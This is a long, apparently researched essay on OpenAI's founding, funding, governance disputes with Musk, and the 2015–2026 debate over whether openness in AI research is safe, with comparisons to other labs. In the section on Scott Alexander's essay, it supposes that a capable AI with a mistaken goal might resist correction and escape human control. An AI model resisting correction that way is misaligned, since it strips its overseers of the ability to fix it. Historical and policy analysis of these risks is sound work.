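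On an early page of its website, from when it had a staff of 60, OpenAI wrote that it would not keep information private for private benefit. But it expected "in the long term" to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns, although Altman had planned such a process for the first day.

The certificate of incorporation was much stricter about money. OpenAI was "not organized for the private gain of any person". It irrevocably dedicated its property to its charitable purposes, and if it closed, any remaining assets had to go to another charity or to the government. The certificate contained a weaker commitment to openness, under which OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Musk later alleged that a "Founding Agreement" prohibited OpenAI from abandoning its non-profit form. According to Fortune (2024),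 he failed to produce such an agreement and argued that the certificate reflected it.

OpenAI was legally bound in how it used its assets, but hardly at all on safety. Its certificate does not contain the word "safety", though OpenAI told California, when describing its activities, that it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology".

### Writing the announcement

While the lawyers worked on the documents, the founders argued about publicity. On 22 November Brockman sent Musk a draft of the launch post. He wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group and turn the discussion towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". He also thought this was the best way to become a leading research institution, and that the message had to appeal mainly to the researchers they wanted to hire. Musk preferred to address the general public, because he saw "a lot of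 value to having the public root for us to succeed".

On 8 December, the day the certificate was filed, Musk sent Altman his own opening paragraphs for the release and said its whole point was to attract top talent. In his draft he warned about concentrated power, and an hour later Altman simplified the warning to say that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". Over the next three days, somebody removed this warning, the statement's only direct reference to the founders' main fear, and added its only reference to safety, the phrase "as is possible safely". Conn and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both copied that phrase at the time.

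The founders also talked in private about being in the right. On the morning of the launch, as DeepMind prepared counteroffers, Altman told Musk that the recruits felt great. He paraphrased them as saying that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. That afternoon Musk wrote to the new staff that bigger organisations had them hopelessly outnumbered, "but we have right on our side and that counts for a lot".

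In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025), Altman instead emphasised that the pitch to recruits had been "just come build AGI", and said it worked because the idea was so heretical that it attracted only original thinkers. That may explain why people left Facebook or a university, but not why they would turn down DeepMind, which had been trying to build AGI for five years and was much further ahead. For recruits who chose OpenAI over DeepMind, its claim to be the more principled laboratory probably mattered more, along with the pay and the chance to work in San Francisco.

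### Many AIs instead of one

In an interview at the launch, Musk and Altman explained to Levy why they thought OpenAI would make the world safer. Scott Alexander quotes the interview in his essay on the Future of Life Institute's website. Levy asked whether OpenAI would empower a "Dr. Evil" by giving its work to everyone. Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that if many people had AIs, they would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. The really bad case, he said, would be a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

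The theory is that spreading AI widely protects people against accidents, misuse and concentrated power, but it depends on several assumptions.

For a well-meaning majority to protect everyone, defence has to be roughly as easy as attack. Societies keep most criminals in check, but a person with a deadly virus needs to succeed only once, while everyone else has to guard against him all the time. If powerful AI makes such a virus easier to design than to stop, a well-meaning majority is not much protection.

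The AIs also have to stay about equally capable. Alexander thought that an AI might go from roughly the intelligence of a cow to far beyond human within weeks, in which case the first to get there would have no equals to keep it in check. And their owners have to be able to control them. Alexander joked that if Dr. Evil used a superintelligent AI for his own purposes, people should weep with joy, because it would mean somebody had worked out how to control one.

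The founders knew the theory was uncertain. Musk told Levy that they had debated the Dr. Evil question "quite a bit", and within a month Sutskever wrote to the others that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. In March 2016, a fact-checker for Wired asked Brockman whether OpenAI believed that putting AI into as many hands as possible was humanity's best chance. He replied that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep a bad actor in check, but that he would not claim to have all the answers.

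The founders' wish to be first was a further problem. According to Vanity Fair's *Elon Musk's Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse* (2017), Musk thought it better to try to get super-AI first and then distribute it than to leave it hidden in the hands of an elite. Under that plan, one organisation would for a time hold an unmatched AI, which Altman had called the really bad case, and everyone else would depend on its willingness to give up the advantage. OpenAI's claim to be safe therefore depended heavily on its governance, and a self-appointed board of three was a weak safeguard.

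### Larry Page and the fear of DeepMind

Musk traces OpenAI to a quarrel with Google's Larry Page, once a close friend. According to his sworn testimony, reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026), Page predicted in 2015 that AI would bring utopia, and Musk worried that Page was not taking the risks seriously. Page then called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. Musk told the jury that this was why OpenAI existed. He had given a similar account three years earlier, when Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that Page "did not care about AI safety, or at least at the time he didn't".

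Accounts disagree about when Larry Page and Elon Musk argued about AI. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, as summarised by Fortune (2023), places the argument at a birthday party in 2013. Soon afterwards, Musk urged Demis Hassabis not to sell DeepMind to Google, because "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'* follows a New York Times report that Page used the word at Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015, at a Napa Valley resort.

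The date of the insult affects how plausible Musk's claim about OpenAI's origin is. Musk turned 44 on 28 June 2015. Altman had suggested the project to him a month earlier, and Musk had agreed to the detailed plan on 24 June. If the insult came at that party, it can hardly have given him the idea, though it may have made him keener. If it came in 2013, it fits well with his attempt to keep DeepMind away from Google. The two men may also have had the same argument more than once. None of these accounts comes from Page.

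The emails are better evidence of Musk's fear, because he wrote them at the time and did not expect a jury to read them. In February 2016 he told his colleagues that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Sutskever answered that nobody could build human-level AI yet because the key ideas were missing. Three days later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its winning would be really bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

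That phrase is a hostile description of Hassabis's hope for a single careful project. Hassabis thought such a project would protect against a race, but Musk thought the project itself was the danger. The suspicion extended to joint work on safety. In a 2018 email, Brockman wrote that Hassabis had originally created the Partnership on AI "to steal OpenAI's thunder".

### How much of the $1 billion arrived?

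Altman and Brockman had first planned to raise $100 million. Musk proposed the larger figure of $1 billion and promised to provide whatever the other donors did not. Some of the press treated this as money OpenAI already had. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, wrote that several technology giants had banded together "to invest $1 billion". Levy more carefully described pledges that the donors would pay over a long period.

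The non-profit received about an eighth of the money pledged. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) gives the totals as less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. This agrees with the tax filings, which according to TechStory show $133.2 million in donations up to the end of 2021. Y Combinator's research arm, which OpenAI had named as a donor at the launch, never gave anything.

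Musk's own contribution varies with the source:

| Source | Musk's donations |
|---|---|
| Musk in 2023 | $100 million |
| OpenAI in 2024 | Less than $45 million |
| Reports of the 2026 trial | $38 million, or at least that much |

Mollman (2023) reported the first figure in *Elon Musk fumes over OpenAI becoming '$30B market cap for-profit'*, but nothing in the later accounts supports it. The other two are consistent, because $38 million is less than $45 million. The gap may also depend on what counts as a gift. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) separated Musk's cash from his non-cash contributions and argued that he had not himself made the cash donations he was suing over. At least some of his money reached OpenAI indirectly. In 2016, while OpenAI was waiting for its tax exemption, his foundation gave $10 million to another young charity, which passed the same amount on to OpenAI.

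Musk did not keep his promise to cover whatever other donors did not give towards the $1 billion. If they gave a little over $90 million, he would have owed about $900 million. In his defence, nobody had set a date, and OpenAI had not expected to spend much of the money soon. It also raised more than the $100 million Altman and Brockman first had in mind. But the $1 billion pledge made the non-profit look able to compete with Google on donations alone, and within two years its founders had concluded that it could not.

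### The fight over control

The cost of computing led OpenAI's founders to reconsider its non-profit structure. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that its hardware spending would then have to grow exponentially every year. He thought AGI might eventually need up to $10 billion of hardware. Musk had said that month that the non-profit had been right early on but might no longer be, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Brockman sketched a path from a non-profit to a for-profit company in 2018, and later to a government project.

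They could not agree on who would run the company. Musk wanted to be chief executive, with 50% to 60% of the shares. On 13 September he proposed that he appoint four directors and that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever hold three seats between them. He said he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to perhaps 16 people, with his four making up a quarter.

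Musk's proposal did not guarantee that the board would grow. A new director needed the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could block an addition. This meant that his four directors could have kept their majority for as long as he liked. He said that he did not want lasting control, and he may have meant it, but the others would have had to trust him. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) shows that two days later he registered a company for the purpose, under the name Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies.

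On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, so they said it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. They were also uneasy about Altman, whose reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They admitted that they had not pressed the question of control earlier because they had been thinking about what their shares would be worth.

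That admission makes the email more credible and shows how close they came to accepting Musk's terms. They had founded the laboratory to prevent concentrated power, but spent weeks negotiating an arrangement that would concentrate it, partly because they expected to get rich. Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough and would not fund OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

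The quarrel left OpenAI short of money. Musk stopped his quarterly donations in 2017, and Reid Hoffman covered salaries for a time. Altman testified that OpenAI had an extremely short runway of cash, according to trial reports collected in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. OpenAI sought $100 million in 2018 and raised just under $50 million. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, and left the board in February 2018 after the other board members refused.

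### From the Charter to a public benefit corporation

In January 2018, as Musk was losing interest, Brockman wrote to him that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground". He thought OpenAI could keep it only by trying its best to remain a non-profit and by putting more effort into safety than the "fig leaf" Musk had noticed at other institutions.

The Charter, which OpenAI prepared that April, was its most detailed promise so far. In the draft that Altman sent to Musk, OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". OpenAI would avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrated power. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help, which no rival had offered to do. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years.

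This was a serious answer to the problem of racing, which the founders had ignored in 2015. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival shared its values and how close the rival was to building AGI, and by then it would have strong commercial reasons to decide that the rival didn't qualify. The Charter also replaced the 2015 aim of spreading AI itself with a promise to spread its benefits, which a company can do while keeping the technology to itself. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that OpenAI similarly dropped its wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities" from its tax return for 2018.

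In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company that could take investors' money. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would belong to the non-profit. The non-profit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and staff signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if it cost them their money. Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it.

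These were stronger safeguards than anything in the 2016 bylaws, and OpenAI wrote them into contracts. The cap was loose, since it would affect nobody until an investment had grown a hundredfold. The non-profit's board had the legal power to remove the head of the company, but it could not make the decision last. In November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. He was back within days, and two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

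A year later, in December 2024, OpenAI proposed to go further. According to Wikipedia, the company would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It would have no profit cap, and the non-profit would no longer control it. In May 2025 OpenAI withdrew the proposal to end the non-profit's control. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) promised that the non-profit would keep control and also become a large shareholder.

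OpenAI restructured that October under conditions set out in its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025). The company had to have the same mission as the non-profit and publish the Charter, and the non-profit's directors had to act in support of the mission. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the conversion, had objected to the plan before these terms were final. It argued that under the 2019 structure, the company had a legal duty to put the mission first. Directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty unless the company's certificate creates one, and a controlling shareholder cannot supervise them closely enough to make up for it. If that is right, protecting the mission depends heavily on how determined the non-profit's board is, and the events of 2023 are not encouraging.

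Musk asked a court to undo the restructuring, and lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that the new structure allows OpenAI to sell shares to the public. OpenAI was by then worth $852 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and Brockman had testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion. The 2015 certificate's ban on private gain applied to the non-profit, and Brockman's stake is in the company that the non-profit controls.

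## How open were the laboratories, and was openness thought safe?

OpenAI took its name from openness, but by December 2015 several of its rivals were already sharing much of their work. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest results at conferences and posted them online, sometimes with the code. As Bostrom pointed out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), a laboratory can publish its science and code while hiding its data, its plans or how it makes decisions. He thought most leading developers worked with "a high but not maximal degree of openness".

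| Laboratory | Papers | Tools given away | Kept private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook AI Research (FAIR) | Required of its researchers | Faster modules for Torch; the Big Sur server design | Users' data |
| Google Brain | Published regularly | TensorFlow | Google's training data and the design of its AI chips |
| DeepMind | Published, after internal approval | Contributions to Torch | Members and powers of its safety board |
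| OpenAI | "Strongly encouraged" | Gym | The founders' doubts about publishing |
| Apple | None by October 2015; promised in December 2016 | None comparable | Almost everything |

### Papers

Facebook had the firmest policy on publishing. Yann LeCun told Popular Science in 2015 that his laboratory, FAIR, published "pretty much everything". Shead reports in *Facebook's AI director explained why some of the world's brightest minds might …* that LeCun said at a talk in London the following year that publishing at FAIR was "not just a possibility, it's a requirement". OpenAI, a non-profit named for its openness, only "strongly encouraged" its researchers to publish.

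DeepMind announced its Atari and Go results in *Nature*, which gave it more prestige than conference papers would have. But some of its researchers complained to Hodson that they had to battle through layers of internal approval before they could submit a paper. DeepMind thought it had to be careful not to scare the public with the prospect of AGI, which is a worry about publicity more than about anyone misusing the research. Hodson's sources were mostly anonymous, and he was writing in 2019, so the process may have been lighter in 2015.

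Apple was at the other extreme. In October 2015, AppleInsider's *Apple's secrecy hampering AI development, report says* relayed a Bloomberg report that the company had not produced a single AI research paper. At the previous year's NeurIPS conference, its representatives said who they worked for only when asked. Apple instructed its AI teams to lock their offices whenever they left, and did not tell them what similar teams in the company were doing.

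### Code and hardware

Another group may need months to turn a paper's description of a method into a working program, so several laboratories released the software they used themselves.

On 16 January 2015, according to The Next Web's *Facebook open-sources its deep-learning AI tools* (2015), Facebook released a set of modules for Torch, a free toolkit for building and training neural networks. One of them ran 23.5 times as fast as publicly available code. Facebook noted in its announcement that Google, DeepMind, Twitter and Intel used Torch, so it knew the release would speed up its competitors' research as well as its own. LeCun's team also worked with researchers at DeepMind and Twitter to improve the toolkit, even though the companies were competing to hire the same people.

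Since 2011, Google's researchers had used an internal system called DistBelief, which depended so heavily on Google's own infrastructure that they could hardly share research code with anyone outside. Dean and Monga (2015) announced its replacement in *TensorFlow* on 9 November 2015. Google released TensorFlow under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, change and sell the software. Google's deep-learning researchers all used TensorFlow for their own experiments.

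The first public version of TensorFlow lacked an important feature of DistBelief, which could spread the training of one network over thousands of processor cores. A year after the release, Google's *Celebrating TensorFlow's First Year* listed support for such distributed training among the features added since. By then Google was also improving its translation service by using TensorFlow with Tensor Processing Units, chips that it had designed for this kind of work and that outsiders did not have.

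Late in 2015 Facebook unveiled Big Sur, a server with eight graphics processors that trained networks twice as fast as its previous machines. It planned to give the design to the Open Compute Project, a group that shares plans for data-centre equipment. Popular Science's *Facebook Open-Sources The Computers Behind Its Artificial Intelligence* explains why hardware mattered. In Facebook's tests, two fast ordinary processors took 2 minutes 17 seconds to work through 256 images, while a single graphics processor took 28.5 seconds, nearly five times as fast. A university could study the Big Sur plans for free but still had to buy the eight graphics processors.

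OpenAI's main early release, in April 2016, was Gym, a collection of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, including Atari games. In every task, the learning program chooses an action, and Gym returns a new observation and a reward. This shared format let researchers test different algorithms on identical tasks and compare the scores. On its website, OpenAI described its free tools as "for accelerating AI research". That aim is hard to reconcile with the view that the world needs more time to prepare for AI, but it fits the founders' belief that many people should have AI.

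### Data, patents and governance

Companies were least open with their data. Lukas Biewald, head of the start-up CrowdFlower, argued in BigDATAwire (2015) that Google risked little by releasing TensorFlow because Google's real advantage was its training data. He expected companies to give away more and more algorithms as algorithms mattered less and data mattered more. Biewald had an interest in saying so, since his company paid crowds of people to do small tasks such as labelling data. But the release fits his theory, because Google published the tool for training a network on photographs without releasing the photographs.

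Facebook shared some data, such as bAbI, a set of simple questions and answers for testing whether a program understands a text. In 2018 it wrote that it released data sets "where possible". Invented questions are much easier to release than people's private messages and pictures, which a company ought to keep to itself. More openness about data could have harmed people's privacy, which was already a worry in 2015.

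A laboratory could publish everything and still hold patents that stopped others from using its inventions, because an inventor has to publish an invention to patent it. The Apache licence gave TensorFlow's users permission to use any patents that its contributors held on the software itself, but not Google's other patents. OpenAI's promise to share all its patents was broader than anything its large rivals offered.

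On governance, DeepMind kept secret the board that was supposed to reassure people. OpenAI's bylaws became public because charity law required it to file them. Facebook and Google Brain had less to disclose, because ordinary managers ran them and nobody had promised a different arrangement.

### What the companies gained

LeCun said in London that Facebook published its research to recruit the best people. A scientist's career depends on intellectual influence, he said, so a company that hires researchers and forbids them to talk about their work will "basically ruin their career".

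He was also advertising against a competitor, but Apple's experience supports him. Yoshua Bengio told Bloomberg that the strongest people did not want to work somewhere closed and secret (9to5Mac, 2015). Greg Brockman called Apple "a bit desperate" in a February 2016 email about pay, and added, "I don't think anyone good is saying yes" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). Brockman was a rival recruiter, and he did not mention secrecy as the reason.

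Apple had for years kept its researchers' findings secret as valuable property. This did not put everyone off, and Apple hired Ruslan Salakhutdinov in 2016. But hiring became hard enough that Apple gave up the policy, and that December Salakhutdinov announced at NeurIPS that the company would begin to publish. According to SiliconANGLE (2016), the goal was to attract and retain talent.

Bostrom expected the pull of publication to be strongest for the most capable young researchers, who had the most to gain from showing what they could do. He listed several other selfish reasons for a company to be open:

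- Copying an idea takes time and effort, so the company that had it first can still profit from the head start.
- A company that does original research is better at understanding and using other people's.
- It can measure its own work against outside standards.
- It may own something that becomes more valuable when the idea spreads. A mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore gains from its own deposits even if its rivals copy the method.

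Google and Facebook had so much data, so many computers and so many users that they could give away a method and still earn more from it than a university or a start-up could. OpenAI had no such assets in 2015, so giving away its work would have been a bigger sacrifice once it had work worth copying.

### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Google and Facebook presented openness as good for science and for their products. OpenAI also presented it as a protection against dangerous AI. At the launch, Sam Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". Six days later Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, attacked the idea in *Should AI Be Open?*, which the Future of Life Institute also posted on its site.

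Alexander imagined a race between two researchers. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape human control, and he will test his own for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first, and he works faster because he skips the tests. Dr. Good can therefore win only if he starts well ahead, perhaps because the best researchers have joined him. If he publishes as he goes, he loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral can download the work and switch on the AI while Dr. Good is still testing.

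This argument depends first on sudden progress. If AI improves slowly, Alexander agreed, many groups will probably have systems of about the same ability and can adjust them as they go, and OpenAI's approach makes sense. But he thought a jump was likely. Evolution took about 20 million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with spears, and only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He suspected that intelligence needs a few basic principles and that the rest is mostly size. The birth canal limits the size of human brains, but a programmer who had built an AI as intelligent as a cow could simply simulate more neurons.

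The evolutionary evidence is weaker than it looks. The people who built nuclear weapons had much the same brains as the people who made spears tens of thousands of years earlier. They got further because they had inherited more knowledge and there were more of them. Alexander's point about size has held up better, since results have kept improving as networks have grown, as the Toronto team predicted in 2012. But a network ten times as large needs at least ten times the computing power, which somebody has to pay for and build. In the decade after the essay, AI improved very quickly, but over years rather than weeks, and several companies usually stayed close to the leader. A jump could still come once AI systems do most of the research.

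The argument also depends on a safe AI taking longer to build than an unsafe one. Alexander's example was Google Maps. Its task was simple, excellent engineers had worked on it for years, and tens of millions of people used it, yet it still occasionally gave directions that led off a cliff. Google could correct the mistake, but a very capable AI with a mistaken goal might resist correction, because correction would interfere with that goal. Tests on a weak system also might not show how it would behave once it was much more capable.

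Dr. Amoral would have to do some of the safety work himself, because an AI that ignores his wishes is no use to him. This weakens the case against publishing, but only for faults that show up at once. A developer in a hurry has little reason to look for faults that appear only in rare situations or only once the system has become powerful. Alexander was probably right that safety takes extra time. His case depends heavily on how much, and nobody in 2015 knew whether it would be a week or ten years.

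Dr. Amoral must also be able to use what he downloads. In Alexander's story he feeds the plans into "his supercomputer", but few people own one. Published ideas can spread fast. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun recalls that within eighteen months of the first papers on deep learning for speech, practically every speech-recognition system on mobile phones used a neural network. The companies that made those systems, however, already had the computers.

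Alexander feared that publication would let the most careless person in the world set the pace. Hibbard (2016) replied to him in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He believed that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing, and he wanted public opinion to turn against big secret projects. If he was right about the computing, publication would mainly help other large companies and governments, though some of them may also be dangerously careless.

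Hibbard's point also counts against OpenAI's theory, because publishing the code will not give everyone access to the most capable AI if only a few organisations can afford to train and run it. Within two years OpenAI itself was short of processors, and its founders were discussing how to raise far more money than donors would give.

Publishing also does harm only if the careful team knows something that the careless one does not. In December 2015 OpenAI had no results, so it could hardly give away anything that Google lacked. The danger was that it would catch up and then publish what it knew. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that this had happened. By the time of that essay, OpenAI was widely regarded as a close competitor to DeepMind, which put more pressure on DeepMind to hurry. OpenAI's published results also made it easier for others to compete, some of whom might care less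 about safety than either laboratory did. Both effects are plausible, but OpenAI could have put pressure on DeepMind without publishing anything.

Finally, Alexander argued that a monopoly would be less bad than an accident. He pointed out that people had once feared Microsoft would take over the internet, but Apple and Google had overtaken Microsoft. A government could break up or regulate a company that grew too strong. A company could escape this only if its AI became powerful faster than the government could react, and such sudden progress would make publishing dangerous for the reasons above. He thought that even if Google did take over the world, that would be nowhere near as bad as extinction.

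This is the least convincing part of the essay. AI might take two or three years to go from useful to overwhelming. That is too fast for most antitrust cases but slow enough for rivals to keep up if they can read the leader's research, so openness could prevent a monopoly. Alexander also treated the government as a check on whoever owned the AI, and gave little thought to a government owning it. A dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent would be much worse than a software monopoly. It might still be better than extinction, but the comparison depends on how likely each is, and he estimated neither.

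Alexander was puzzled that people who had read Bostrom would set up OpenAI. He guessed that they had acted in desperation, to keep some careful researchers in a race that was getting faster. He hoped OpenAI had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. Altman had planned one the month before, but OpenAI left it out of its bylaws.

### "Totally OK to not share the science"

The essay reached OpenAI's founders on 2 January 2016. A correspondent, whose name is withheld in the court papers, emailed Elon Musk a link to Alexander's essay, warned him that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might be "very dangerous", and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and Sutskever answered within the hour.

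He did not offer any counter-arguments. He summarised Alexander's reasoning accurately, adding that the unscrupulous person would need an overwhelming amount of hardware, and then wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He explained that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He considered sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" for the time being, because it would help with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

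Sutskever wrote this three weeks after Altman told Levy that everything would be available to everyone. He gave the same reason for publishing that LeCun gave for Facebook, and it had nothing to do with Dr. Evil. He might have had other reasons that he left out of a short email. Still, he had a consistent position on safety, which was to publish while the work was harmless and stop before it became dangerous.

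In March 2016 a fact-checker for Wired asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. In an answer he cleared with Musk, Brockman wrote that this was the best approach in the short term, but that later it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that the benefits would go to the whole world in every case.

Brockman's answer was more honest than Altman's remark to Levy, and a careful reader would have understood from it that "open" had limits. It was also milder than Sutskever's email, because Brockman described only an exception for a dangerous technology, perhaps just a delay, while Sutskever expected openness in general to decline as AI came closer. Brockman also did not mention recruitment.

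By about 2017, OpenAI's mission page included most of the position on openness that OpenAI had held in private. The founding statement had talked about distributing AI itself, but OpenAI now wanted to distribute the benefits of AGI as widely and evenly as possible. The page also allowed secrecy on safety grounds, but not "for private benefit". The condition about private benefit is the most useful because it can be tested.

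### The short run and the long run

Bostrom's paper examines whether a laboratory can safely be open early on and closed later. He distinguishes the control problem, which is how to make an advanced AI do what its designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to ensure that the people who control it use it for the common good. He thanked DeepMind's three founders, among others, for comments.

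He favoured almost any increase in openness in the near term. Sharing software lets more people use it at very little cost, though he expected the effect to be small because so much was already public. He was less sure about the longer term. A rule forcing everyone to share might discourage companies from investing in research, since competitors could copy the results. A single laboratory that chose to be more open would probably speed up progress slightly.

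Bostrom's main worry about the long run was that openness would make the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the competitors. In his example, making an AI safe takes six months of extra work after the rest is finished. A laboratory that is a year ahead can do the work and still be first, but if publication has cut its lead to two months, it has to skip the work or let someone else win. The same problem arises if a safe AI is less capable, for example because it runs a hundred times slower. And when there are many close competitors, at least one will probably go ahead without safeguards.

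Openness makes it less likely that one developer keeps all the benefits, which was Musk's hope. But Bostrom thought its effect on who holds power depends on what is scarce. If computing power is scarce, openness favours rich companies and governments. If the world has enough computing power and lacks only one final idea, a small group could take everybody else's published work, add the idea and win. In that case, OpenAI's openness would make the outcome it most feared more likely.

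He also doubted Altman's claim to Levy that many AIs would keep one another in check. Developers who copy the same published code may copy the same flaw, so their systems could all fail in the same way. Even if the AIs did compete, people would not necessarily be safe, since competition among early humans did little to protect the other hominid species living alongside them.

Bostrom partly supported Sutskever on timing. If dangerous AI is still far off, anything a laboratory publishes now would have spread anyway by the time it matters, so early openness does little harm. But he noted that planning to close later undermines one of the best reasons for openness, which is that it reassures competitors. They have less reason to rush if they expect to share in the results even when they lose, but they cannot count on that if the laboratory can reverse its policy at the critical moment.

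OpenAI could answer that it had promised to share the benefits, which it could do without sharing the science. If so, publishing papers in 2016 was no evidence that it would keep this promise, and outsiders had to rely on its legal structure and its directors.

Bostrom thought openness about safety methods was clearly good, and openness about goals and governance generally good, because it builds trust without helping anyone build a more powerful system. The laboratories, by contrast, shared code and results, which help competitors catch up, and said very little about who would decide what to do with a dangerous system. Krakovna (2016) notes in *Clopen AI* that even safety researchers disagreed about how much technical work to share, and says the fear of leaving AGI to a few people is justified.

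### Openness by 2026

OpenAI became much less open long before anyone agreed that AGI existed. In its GPT-4 technical report of March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training data, citing both safety and competition. An advantage over competitors is a private benefit, so this broke the condition on the old mission page, whatever one thinks of the safety reason. OpenAI released the weights of two smaller models in 2025, but in 2026 it still withholds the weights of its strongest models and sells access to those models. Google does the same with Gemini. Both companies still publish some research.

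Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, stayed open for longer. In 2023 it released Llama, a language model whose weights people could download and run on their own computers. In November of that year, Meta wrote that open science would continue to be part of FAIR's "DNA". Two years later, according to Fortune (2025), LeCun told colleagues he planned to leave and start his own company. By early 2026 he was executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. Meta had lost the person who made publishing a requirement, though his departure does not show that the company has stopped publishing.

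Secrecy at the leading laboratories has not kept AI confined to a few organisations. Hassabis told TIME that freely downloadable models have nearly caught up with the best private ones. If he is right, secrecy has gained these laboratories only a short lead, and they can use it for safety only if the extra work takes less time than their competitors need to catch up.

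## Why did other leading laboratories not present themselves as safety-focused?

DeepMind and OpenAI told people that AI could become dangerous and that they were the ones to build it carefully. The heads of AI research at Facebook, Baidu and the Allen Institute rejected the claim that AI could become dangerous, so they had no reason to present their own laboratories as the careful ones. They thought that a disaster would take extraordinary carelessness, or that human-level AI was too far off for anyone to do useful work on its dangers. Microsoft, IBM and Google Brain took less definite positions. Most of these laboratories claimed to be responsible, by which they meant making useful products, publishing their research and paying attention to jobs and privacy.

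### Facebook and the "stupid engineering mistakes"

On 19 November 2014 Mark Zuckerberg, who had tried to buy DeepMind the year before, invited Elon Musk to dinner at his home in Palo Alto with Yann LeCun and others from Facebook. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) reports that the Facebook group tried to persuade Musk that he was wrong about the danger of AI, but he did not change his mind. They argued this with no reporters present, which suggests that Facebook's leaders believed what they later said in public.

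One of LeCun's reasons was that he doubted AI progress would keep speeding up. He told the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in February 2015 that growth that looks exponential usually runs into some limit and levels off. He set out his main argument a year later in a Facebook post, which *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces. He thought an AI apocalypse extremely unlikely, and at least a few decades away if it was possible at all. He wrote that robots could take over the world only if their builders made "many stupid engineering mistakes" and had no regard for safety. He compared this to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody could turn off.

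The argument depends on how many mistakes a disaster requires. If it took five independent mistakes, each with a 10% chance, the chance of all five would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But mistakes are often not independent, because a company too rushed to fit brakes will probably skip the seat belts as well. The calculation also does not apply if one mistake is enough.

LeCun also joked that if someone built a malevolent general AI, people could build a specialised AI whose only purpose was to destroy it. He wrote that the specialist would win because it could devote all its computing power to the fight. But the specialist would have to anticipate anything a general AI might try, from hacking to persuading people to help it, so it could not be very specialised.

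He did not call disaster impossible. In a question-and-answer session reported in City AM's *Phew! Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat*, he said that "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen".

Zuckerberg made a simpler version of the case. In an interview with a German newspaper, reported in Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg*, he called Musk's fears hysterical and said that machines would serve people by default "unless we really mess something up". In February 2016, according to TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg on AI* (2016), he said that nobody was near understanding how intelligence works and that most AI was pattern recognition. He thought disease or violence was much more likely to cause a disaster than AI was. That April, he told Facebook's developers to "choose hope over fear". In a live video in July 2017, he called Musk's warnings "pretty irresponsible"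 because panic could delay safer cars and better health care. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited".

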